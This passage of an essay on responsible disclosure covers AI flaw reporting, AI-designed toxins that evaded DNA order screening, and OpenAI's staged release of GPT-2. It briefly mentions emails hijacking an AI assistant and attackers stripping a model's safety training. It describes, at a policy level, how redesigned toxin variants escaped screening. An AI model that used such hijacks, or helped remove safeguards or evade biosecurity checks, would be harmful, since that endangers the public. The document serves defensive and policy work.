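How much this matters depends on who would be harmed. If a company runs a customer service assistant on an open model and learns that emails can hijack it, the company has good reason to install a better model or limit what the assistant can do. Like the printer owner in the first section, it benefits from a patch but has to install it. Someone who wants to use a model for harm, such as fraud, has no such incentive. They will keep the old copy, and can often remove its safety training with a modest amount of further training.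 Nobody can block a model running on a criminal's own computer, whereas a transport operator could eventually make its readers refuse old Mifare cards.

Finders therefore can't expect such a misuse flaw to be repaired by the time an embargo ends. There is still good reason for a short embargo, because it may give commercial companies time to protect their own services against the same technique.

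### Reporting systems for AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 position paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a procedure for reporting AI flaws but did not test it. Finders would use a standard report and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to punish people who followed the rules. A central body would pass reports on to everyone affected.

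Majumdar and colleagues describe a system in which each report would carry tags, and organisations would subscribe to the tags that concerned them. Meta might subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, for instance, and a government agency to those about cybersecurity. This would help with open models. Their developers usually don't know who has downloaded the weights, but the people who have could subscribe to reports about the model.

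A year later, FLARE-AI turned part of the proposal into software. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Many AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and some people who found flaws posted them on social media instead. The team also consulted 49 people from 32 organisations between June and August 2025.

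The resulting form opens with questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow. A finder must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The finder can then download the machine-readable report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports this way.

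FLARE-AI has had only modest testing. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had found before, and the team fixed confusing terms and missing options. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and the paper leaves both questions for future work.

FLARE-AI's main feature is that a finder can easily report a flaw to dozens of parties, but this also makes leaks more likely. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract thieves. Their system stores nothing by default, which deals with that risk, but it can't stop a recipient from leaking a report. Wide distribution makes most sense for flaws that attackers have little use for, such as bias in a hiring model, and for techniques that already work against many products. For a flaw like EchoLeak, which depended on the details of one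 company's product, a private report to that company is still better.

### Legal protection for researchers

Someone who tests a commercial model for flaws may have to break its terms of use, for example by trying to make it produce forbidden material. The company can close their account or, in principle, sue. In March 2024 Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies for a "legal safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. They also asked for protection against researchers losing their accounts, since a researcher without access can't continue the work or check a fix. Several hundred people signed an open letter in support of both requests.

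Existing US protections were designed for conventional security research. In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research. This policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and it is unclear how far it covers someone who tests a model for racial bias. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research into AI bias and other harmful outputs from the ban on getting around digital locks. It thought the obstacles researchers described came mostly from sources other than the ban, such as companies' control of their own platforms.

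Companies have some reason to be cautious about promising protection, because an attacker they catch can claim to be a researcher, and an unlimited promise would make it harder to act against that attacker. It is sensible to make protection conditional on rules of conduct, because a company can check whether someone took other people's data or reported the flaw promptly. Volkswagen's injunction over the Megamos chip shows why finders want the promise in advance.

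A company's promise also has no effect on criminal law. If an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, keeping the evidence or sending it to the developer may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few of the 12 reporting systems gave any guidance on this. FLARE-AI does not accept such reports and directs the finder to the appropriate authorities.

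## AI-designed toxins and the screening of DNA orders

In October 2023, researchers at Microsoft used AI tools to expose a weakness in the software that DNA manufacturers use to spot dangerous orders. They deliberately copied software makers' disclosure procedure by telling the companies privately, waiting for updates and publishing the full study in *Science* two years later. The updated software catches far more orders for AI-designed toxins, but the updates didn't change the AI tools or the toxins themselves.

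### How companies check an order

A biologist who wants to study a protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a synthesis company, which makes the DNA from the sequence she sends. According to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), short pieces can arrive within a day and whole genes in about a week. The same service could supply someone who wants a toxin or part of a virus. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group, began to address this risk in 2009, and the US government issued its first recommendations in 2010.

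*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes how software compares each DNA order with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches for review. The company filling the order also considers who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

Screening software has had to adapt before. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and DNA can encode most amino acids in several ways, so two very different DNA sequences can produce the same protein. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, recalled in a Microsoft podcast that once biologists began routinely rewriting DNA to suit different host organisms, every company had to compare the resulting proteins as well as the DNA.

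AI protein-design tools change the amino acids themselves. A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and quite different chains of amino acids can fold into similar shapes. The tools can propose new chains that should fold much like a known protein, which is useful for designing medicines but could also disguise a toxin. A company can't add every possible variant to its screening list. An average protein has about 300 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, which allows 20³⁰⁰ chains, or roughly 10³⁹⁰.

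### From ricin to 72 proteins

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, so he asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available tools could rewrite a toxin so that screening would miss it. They generated thousands of variants of ricin, a plant toxin, on a computer. Two large DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, then ran the sequences through their screening software without making any DNA. Up to 100% of the variants escaped detection, as Ticong (2025) reports in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*.

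Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies writes screening software, saw the same result with 10,000 variants. He describes this in The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). According to the article, four companies took part in this first test, but Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* names only Twist and IDT. The article's count may mistakenly come from the later study, which covered four screening tools.

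Beal's software had searched for long stretches that matched a known toxin, and the variants had none. His team changed the software to focus on the parts most important to the toxin's structure, which the design tools had preserved.

A fix tuned to ricin might detect only ricin, so the researchers widened the test to 72 proteins: 62 toxins, most of them export-controlled, and 10 viral proteins. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the researchers generated 76,080 variants with three open source tools and sent them to the developers of four screening tools.

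Before the updates, the four tools flagged nearly all the natural proteins, but their results on the variants differed widely. Wittmann said that some flagged hardly any of the variants most likely to work. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that after the updates, the tools caught an average of 97% of the variants more likely to work.

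The remaining 3% is a share of only the variants that a computer rated as more likely to work, although Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* gives it as a share of the variants in general. It is also an average over four tools, and a real order goes to one company, whose tool may do better or worse than average.

### What the computer could not establish

The researchers used another AI tool to predict the shape of each variant. They scored each variant on the prediction's confidence level and on how closely the predicted shape matched the natural protein's. They considered variants that scored well on both measures more likely to work.

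Nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would fold as predicted or remain toxic. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University said that producing a useful amount of a working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. He also said that many of the variants might be impractical to make, and noted that the study acknowledges this limitation.

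This means the 97% figure could be too low or too high. If none of the missed variants would work, the updated tools missed nothing dangerous among those counted. But the computer may have given low scores to some variants that would work, which left them out of the count, and the tools may be worse at catching those.

Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that making some of the toxins would be an important reality check, but that treaties against biological weapons might forbid it (Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025)). Wittmann and others instead made redesigned versions of harmless proteins. Summarising the result in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) write that the design tools they tested may not be good enough to keep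 a protein working while changing it so much that updated screening misses it. That is the most reassuring evidence so far, although harmless proteins are an imperfect substitute for toxins and design tools are improving.

The 2026 paper also tested whether the four screening tools could recognise a variant from pieces of its DNA. US guidance from 2024 asked for screening of pieces 200 letters long, and recommended that tools handle pieces of 50 letters by October 2026. Two of the tools worked well at 50 letters without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and the other raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

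Wittmann and colleagues scored each tool from −1 to 1, where 1 means it sorted every sequence correctly. Scores on 50-letter sequences ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless sequences, a tool that misclassified 10% of each kind would score 0.8, and one that misclassified 25% of each would score 0.5.

False alarms matter because almost every customer is honest. If a company screens a million harmless sequences a year and wrongly flags one in a thousand, its staff must investigate a thousand cases. A company that finds this too expensive may make its screening less strict.

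The follow-up used only variants that at least three of the four tools had already caught as whole sequences, so it provides little information about the variants that escaped detection in the first study. It also identifies the tools only by number, so a DNA company can't use it to choose among them.

### Who knew before publication

Twist and IDT learned of the weakness first because they ran the test. Horvitz and Wittmann then showed their paper to a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. At the workshop in October 2023, a White House biosecurity official, Greg McKelvey, held up the paper and told Horvitz he probably didn't want to distribute it.

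According to another account from the project, a White House official called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. Horvitz asked Microsoft's head of security how software companies handle such flaws, and modelled the response on a computer emergency response team.

Unlike NXP and Volkswagen, which had resisted, the makers of the screening tools cooperated, and several of their employees, including Beal, became co-authors. Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist and chairs the IGSC, said he first felt gratitude and excitement. The makers had good reason to cooperate, since they sell or depend on screening and the finder was offering free help.

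Wittmann said that all major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two. Testing the patch on the other proteins took much longer. Around July 2024, after about ten months of confidential work, the group told the IGSC's members what it had found and where to get updated software. The consortium has more than 40 members in 10 countries. Until that notice, any member that didn't use one of the major platforms presumably remained exposed, as the smaller cloud companies did before Meltdown became public. Diggans said the members were grateful and comforted that a solution already existed.

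The weakness became public after about 14 months, when the group posted a preliminary paper in December 2024, although Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* calls the work a two-year confidential project. Wittmann says the group wrote the first paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent between a year and a half and two years deciding how much to reveal.

### Graded access to the data

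Some of the experts the group consulted wanted full publication so that others could build better defences, and some thought the details were too dangerous to share at all. *Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce, according to The Tech. Horvitz wasn't surprised, since the group had been trying to prevent people with bad intentions from replicating the work.

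The group eventually kept the sensitive material out of the paper and gave it to IBBIS to distribute. To decide what to hold back, the authors asked whether publishing an item would help a malicious person more than the tools already available to everyone. They sorted what remained into three tiers:

- the sequences of the variants;
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening tools had flagged;
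- the computer code that generated and tested them.

Applicants give their identity, their affiliation and the reason for their request. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each application, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. Alexanian said most people with a recognisable institution and a reason should get access, and that IBBIS explains each refusal to the applicant and invites a reply. The rules also allow IBBIS to release material once it is no longer dangerous, and to hand the collection to another organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently.

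The arrangement let the researchers publish more than they otherwise would have. Alexanian said that the *Science* paper restored much of the information missing from the preliminary version, and that other scientists had found the study convincing because it contained real data.

The restriction gives less protection against skilled people, who could rebuild the process from open source tools. Beal accepted this, saying that "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them". Like Anthropic's 30-day delay in publishing technical details, it mainly affects people who would otherwise copy finished work. A recipient could also leak the files, and IBBIS can't take them back.

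IBBIS is only partly the neutral third party that AIChE describes, because Alexanian co-wrote the study and Microsoft pays for the programme. A scientist who wanted the data in order to challenge the study might reasonably prefer a different gatekeeper.

### The H5N1 papers

Governments had tried and failed to create a similar arrangement in 2012. The previous year, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use in place of people in flu research. H5N1 seldom infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

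In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. It also wanted the government to find a way to give those details to people who needed them. The board feared that the papers would help someone cause a pandemic. Supporters of publication replied that health officials needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that other scientists needed them to check the results.

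Flu researchers paused this kind of work in January 2012, initially for 60 days but eventually for a year. In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. They saw no practical way to set up restricted sharing quickly, partly because it was unclear who would hold the details and who would decide on requests. The advisory board reconsidered in March, after the authors revised their papers and explained their results further. It supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. After the Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence, both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

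IBBIS now controls access to the variant sequences, a role that nobody filled for the H5N1 details in 2012. Its task is also easier, because relatively few specialists need the sequences to improve screening software. The H5N1 details were meant for laboratories and health ministries in every country where the virus might appear, and they probably would not have stayed secret after being shared that widely.

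The Microsoft group also had a problem that could be fixed before publication. Delaying the flu papers longer would have given officials time to prepare, but no company could have released a fix. A later team also had nothing to patch when it used an AI model to generate 40,000 molecules resembling nerve agents in under six hours. The team withheld the structures and published only a warning.

### A repair to the checkpoint

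After DNA screening is updated, a working variant of ricin is still as poisonous as before, and design tools can still propose it. A software patch, by contrast, makes a malformed image harmless. The closest equivalent for the human body is a vaccine or antidote, which can take years to develop and has to be given to each person.

Microsoft concedes that the comparison with a zero day isn't perfect, because the group was looking for weaknesses before any attack. That seems a minor difference, since finders often report software flaws before anyone attacks. The larger difference is that the group repaired the screening, not the hazard itself. Screening therefore resembles the central records a transport operator uses to catch forged travel cards, and it works only on orders that pass through it.

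Some DNA synthesis is never screened. AIChE notes that screening is voluntary and that some companies sell benchtop machines that let laboratories synthesize designs themselves. A company can also screen without installing the update. A DNA company that ignores a screening update saves money and leaves the risk to strangers, whereas a website owner who ignores a PHP patch puts their own server at risk. A malicious customer will also prefer a company that doesn't check. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes the same problem between countries, which hesitate to put their own companies at a disadvantage. It proposes free, automated screening, which would remove much of the cost but not the work of following up alarms.

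The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* is more optimistic, estimating that risk would fall meaningfully if about 80% of commercial providers screened, as long as outsiders couldn't tell which ones did. But if funders require laboratories to use a company that screens, the laboratories need to know which ones do, so this will be hard to keep secret.

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that the screening of DNA orders will remain effective. He argues in HotHardware's *Researchers Warn AI Can Design Zero-Day Biology Threats With Deadly Toxins* that defenders will have to retreat from it and should start looking for other places to intervene. David Relman of Stanford University praised the study but said it left people wondering what to do.

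The authors agree with much of this. Adam Clore of IDT called the situation "something of an arms race", and Wittmann said that screening should be one of many lines of defence. Alexanian replies that a biological design can't hurt anyone until someone makes it, so production is a good place for a safeguard. Wittmann and colleagues also concede that existing tools will stop working if AI can design functional proteins that barely resemble natural ones. They disagree with Cohen mainly about how soon that will happen, and the laboratory results suggest that it hasn't happened yet.

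Diggans offered another reason for calm. Twist had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, and he thought the number of people really trying to misuse DNA synthesis might be close to zero. Software, by contrast, has many attackers. But Twist's count can't include orders that its software missed. Companies that kept their records could look for missed orders by running the updated tools on them.

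### Screening rules in 2026

*Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*, from April 2026, reports that the United Kingdom, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have put forward guidance or legislation on screening. The UK's 2024 guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding requirements in its Biotech Act in December 2025.

The 2024 US framework would require scientists with federal research funding to buy from companies that screen orders, which leaves out customers who don't need such funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. That October, about two months after the deadline, Diggans said officials were still rewriting it. Wittmann and colleagues were still using the 2024 version as their benchmark in July 2026.

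A legal duty to screen would cover companies that now decline to do so, but it could also lock in today's method. According to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, list-based screening is likely to miss future AI-generated sequences that match nothing on the lists. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes predicting what a protein does, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. Wittmann and colleagues say that no such system is ready for use, and that a short piece of DNA may not contain enough information to predict function. Until such a system is ready, a rule that requires companies to pass regular tests would probably stay effective longer than one that prescribes a list. Diggans wants to repeat the Microsoft study every six months, and pointed out in October 2025 that the design tools used in the study were already two years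 old.

Others would control the design tools as well. In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, proposed in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that access to each tool should depend on its risk. Wittmann doubts safeguards inside the models, because a model that can design a useful protein can also design a harmful one. CSIS adds that users have already undone one openly released model's safeguards by training it further. The tools in the Microsoft study were open source too, so limiting access by risk could work only for tools that developers haven't yet released.

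## GPT-2: withholding a capability that had no patch

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, still controlled every copy of GPT-2, a program that wrote convincing text. It feared misuse, so it withheld the full version and released increasingly large versions until November. OpenAI borrowed terms from computer security, but it had no vendor to notify, and there was no fault to repair because the risk came from the program working as intended.

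### Four models in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. Given an opening sentence, it could continue in the same style for a page or so. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that users needed a few tries to get a good sample. About half the samples were reasonable on topics common in the training text, such as Brexit. GPT-2 sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

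OpenAI thought people might use a system like GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. It therefore published a technical paper and a much smaller model, and withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. It called this an "experiment in responsible disclosure" and noted that researchers in biotechnology and cybersecurity had long debated how to publish research that could be misused. OpenAI was not sure the decision was right. It knew that others could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give AI researchers time to discuss the consequences.

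In February OpenAI did not commit to further releases and said only that it would discuss its strategy again in six months. It announced a staged release policy in May, along with the second model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the process, gives the sizes and dates below. Size is measured in parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, and larger models generally wrote more coherently.

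| 2019 | Parameters | Also published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four models and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

The full model came out on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). That was 264 days after the announcement, longer than the 216 days that Intel and its partners kept Meltdown secret.

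### What OpenAI did with the time

OpenAI gave four research institutions early access to the unreleased models. Under its standard agreement, a partner reported every four weeks and showed OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether GPT-2's text could still be detected after the model was trained further on a particular kind of writing.

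OpenAI chose which outsiders could examine the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that testers could share unflattering results without fear of losing that access.

At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain studied whether people found articles written by GPT-2 credible. In one early group, 72% did, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model in August, it said that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

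In a later survey, people rated the credibility of text from the three larger models at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of ten. OpenAI took the small last increase as a reason to release the full model. But comparing each model only with the previous one can hide the total increase. More than three quarters of the rise from 6.07 to 6.91 had come with the August model, which was already public.

Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts. The resulting models wrote propaganda that fitted each ideology. An existing detector missed most of it but almost never flagged human writing, so the researchers thought even a few flagged texts from one source would be grounds for suspicion.

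OpenAI's first detector was a simple program that compared the frequency of words and pairs of words. It was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest model and 74% on text from the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 97% and 93% when GPT-2 chose each word from only the 40 most likely, but an attacker can choose the setting that is harder to detect. Another method used GPT-2 itself to detect GPT-2 text. It was 83 to 85% accurate, but only 76% accurate when the generator had been trained further on Amazon reviews. The best detector, released in November, identified the full model's text with about 95% accuracy.

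OpenAI estimated that a working system for detecting machine-written text would need to be 99.9 to 99.99% accurate. Suppose a platform receives a million posts, 1% of them machine-written, and its detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It flags 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so only about one flagged post in six is machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, about ten in eleven are. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that platforms should also look at information about a post, such as how quickly someone wrote it and how many accounts share an internet address, which platforms already used to catch human spammers.

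OpenAI also watched public forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse, but no sign that they had written code for it, and the discussion had faded by mid-May. It attributed the interest to press coverage of its own announcement. By November it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". That finding covers mainly amateurs and people with moderate programming skills, since OpenAI admitted that it couldn't see what governments and sophisticated criminals were doing. It is also weak evidence of how people would use the largest model, because the public had only the smaller ones until a copy of the largest was released in August.

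### The critics and the norm

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction of AI academics as largely negative. They said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it only for publicity. In posts collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science, and Mark Riedl pointed out that withholding the model made it seem more impressive while preventing anyone from checking.

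Riedl's complaint is serious whatever OpenAI's motives were, because researchers who can't run a model can't confirm its results or build on it. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient, described the announcement as the end of OpenAI's "love affair with open source". By OpenAI's account, the publicity also prompted the talk of misuse on the forums.

The delay also failed to keep the capability scarce. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. That month Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University released their own copy of the full model in *OpenGPT-2*. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to reproduce, and they had shown that it wasn't by reproducing it themselves. Cohen said in *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned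 As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, published by Analytics India Magazine, that publication would help researchers guard against future abuse.

Defenders of the delay cared less about GPT-2 itself than about the precedent the delay might set. The Gradient's essay *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered misuse before release. OpenAI said in February that the field would eventually need publication norms. In November, although larger models were already public, it kept to its staged release schedule to give others a complete example to learn from.

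There is some evidence that the habit spread. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released Grover, a fake-news generator built for research, in stages. Hugging Face and AI21 also held back larger models. After talking to other researchers, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, dropped his plan to publish his own copy of GPT-2. But one group's decision to publish made everyone else's restraint ineffective for that model. Later attempts could fail faster. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service, and someone leaked the model 12 days later.

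### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe of Oxford thought that both sides had borrowed too much from software security. They give the example of Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, who first criticised OpenAI on the grounds that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one, he said that they were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access to them, as in information security. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that OpenAI's embargo was too long, because a software embargo often lasts only about a month. But a software embargo is supposed to last as long as the repair takes, and OpenAI had no repair on which to base an end date.

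Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether publishing a piece of research helps attackers more than defenders. They left out accidents and the wider benefits of open science, so a finding against publication would still have to be weighed against those benefits. Their answer depends on five factors.

Publication gives attackers little if they would get the knowledge anyway. Software constantly has new flaws to find, and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery, so someone else may well find the same flaw. GPT-2 was harder to reproduce because training it took skill and expensive computing. A government could probably have done it, but Shevlane and Dafoe warned against judging by the most capable attacker when many others had fewer resources.

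Whether attackers can use a disclosure depends on what is released and how skilled they are. Working exploit code lets even an unskilled person attack a vulnerable computer. A paper about GPT-2 would mostly help experts, while the trained model would help people who could write a program but couldn't afford the training. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. For GPT-2, that zone probably included the makers of spam tools, whom OpenAI put in the middle of its three tiers of attackers.

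**Will defenders look for a remedy, and do they need the publication to find one?** A software vendor often doesn't know about a flaw until someone reports it, and then has an obvious reason to work on a fix. In the case of GPT-2, many people already knew that a machine could write fake news, and large platforms such as Facebook employed AI researchers who could have reached the same results.

Programmers can usually remove a software flaw with a small change, but using GPT-2 to deceive people exploits their assumption that a fluent, sensible message comes from a person. Shevlane and Dafoe compare this with a fraud in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People have good reasons to recognise each other by voice, so removing this "vulnerability" would mean giving up something useful. Detecting generated text is an imperfect substitute for a patch, because an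 attacker can discard the texts that a detector catches and send the rest.

A patch spreads more easily than a warning. A website can install a patch for all its visitors at once, and many programs update themselves. A warning about machine-written text works only if millions of readers change their habits, and it may also lead them to distrust true information.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. They also rejected the argument that somebody else would publish soon, and said researchers should choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow. This is reasonable for setting a norm, since otherwise every group could justify publishing by saying that another group soon would. It is less helpful to a laboratory deciding how long to keep withholding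 a model after a copy is already public. OpenAI did consider the likelihood of replication when it released the second model in May.

### Where the comparison needs correcting

Software is often harder to repair than Shevlane and Dafoe describe. They say that patches are often easy to create and fully resolve the flaw, but programmers have spent more than eight years adding defences against Spectre, and most PHP installations were running unsupported versions when PHP2Shell became public. The makers of the Mifare and Megamos chips couldn't send out a patch.

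Shevlane and Dafoe discuss a similar case. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. He saw no simple and fully effective countermeasure except replacing the system. Locks and travel cards therefore have more in common with GPT-2 than with a browser that updates itself. The important difference is whether someone can change the exposed system cheaply everywhere it is used, and that depends only partly on whether AI is involved.

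Some harms from AI have workable remedies. A company that receives a payment request in an executive's faked voice can call the executive back on a known number before paying. Email providers can block spam based on the sender's behaviour, however well the message is written. DNA synthesis companies can screen orders for AI-designed toxins. A misleading news story is harder to counter, because no single organisation stands between the writer and the reader. A delay could therefore help much more with some of the four harms OpenAI named in February than with others.

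Detection research also suggests that a developer can help defenders without publishing everything. The Grover team had argued that the best defence against a text generator was the generator itself, which is a reason to release it. But OpenAI found that a detector built on RoBERTa, a model not designed to generate text, outperformed one of the same size built on GPT-2. Such detectors learn from samples, and OpenAI had published samples from all four models in May. This answers only part of the Grover team's argument, because samples can't cover every way an attacker might alter the model.

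Shevlane and Dafoe compared the effects of publication and didn't ask what people could do during a delay, so their framework doesn't show that waiting is pointless when no remedy exists. In a software embargo, a small group prepares the repair in secret, but OpenAI had announced GPT-2's abilities, so anyone who might be harmed could prepare openly.

### Using time without a patch

A delay helps only if preparation starts before the capability spreads. Suppose companies need twelve months to change how they approve payments, and a developer warns them about a voice generator but holds it back for nine months. If the companies start preparing when they hear the warning, they are exposed to fraud for three months instead of twelve. If they wait for the first frauds, they are still exposed for twelve months, starting nine months later.

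OpenAI hoped in 2019 that the public would learn to mistrust what it read "a little more". But the work OpenAI described was mostly research rather than changes in how banks, newspapers or schools operated. Solaiman and colleagues had mentioned that people in education might need to track how a text was written. Many schools were still unprepared for machine-written essays when ChatGPT arrived three years later.

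Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, recommend staged release as a way to give society time to adapt, and set out what it could do. They divide the measures by the point at which they interrupt the harm, as in this example of an AI that writes phishing emails to a company's staff:

- **avoidance** makes the misuse harder or riskier, for instance by keeping employees' contact details private;
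- **defence** stops the misuse from succeeding, through staff training, warnings about suspicious emails, and tighter limits on who can open sensitive files;
- **remedy** limits the damage afterwards, for instance by keeping false documents on the server so that a thief can't trust what he stole.

For elections, the equivalents include criminal penalties for interference, labels showing where a photograph came from, and, in extreme cases, a second vote. None of these changes the AI model. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that knowing about a danger doesn't ensure a response. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely understood, and institutions may lack the money, skill or international agreement to act sooner.

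In 2025 Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made the fullest case for using the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. She calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The most advanced models become more expensive to train each year, but matching any fixed level of ability rapidly becomes cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and a company's claim two years later to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A government that tried to keep such an ability scarce forever would have to monitor a growing number of people and would become less effective at it.

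Toner would instead accept short restrictions and use the time to prepare. Governments could help power and water companies improve security, stockpile protective equipment, and expand disease monitoring. Better forecasts would lengthen the buffer by letting this work start earlier. She concedes that the buffer may still be too short, especially if someone finds a way to make models that are already public much more capable.

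Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, are more sceptical of restrictions. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that the best private models are at most a few months ahead of what the public can get. Toner's estimate of a couple of years was for how long it takes before an ability that once needed a world-class computing centre can run on a laptop. The shorter estimate is more relevant for an attacker who can pay for a hosted model or rent computers. It is also shorter than the nine months OpenAI took to release GPT-2 in full, and few schools or hospitals could reorganise their security in a few months.

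Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want governments to invest in protection now, whatever developers decide to release. They suspect that governments haven't done so because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while an official can restrict a few AI companies by order. This also weakens the argument for delay, since the agencies that would have to use the time have been slow to act. Restrictions could even make them slower by making the danger seem less urgent.

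Software is a more promising case because those who need to act include vendors, which have engineers and established ways to distribute repairs. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that an advanced model could find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable one. A developer that withheld such a model could let defenders use it first, giving them more than a warning.

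## Claude Mythos Preview: restricting a model while software is repaired

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws. It gave the model to selected companies and software projects, hoping they would fix their systems before attackers had equally capable tools. Software maintainers could repair these flaws, whereas no patch could fix the danger that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-2 in 2019, which was people's trust in fluent text. By November, as far as Anthropic knew, open source maintainers had patched about an eighth of the flaws it had reported to them. The restriction had also changed several times by then.

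### Who got the model, and on what terms

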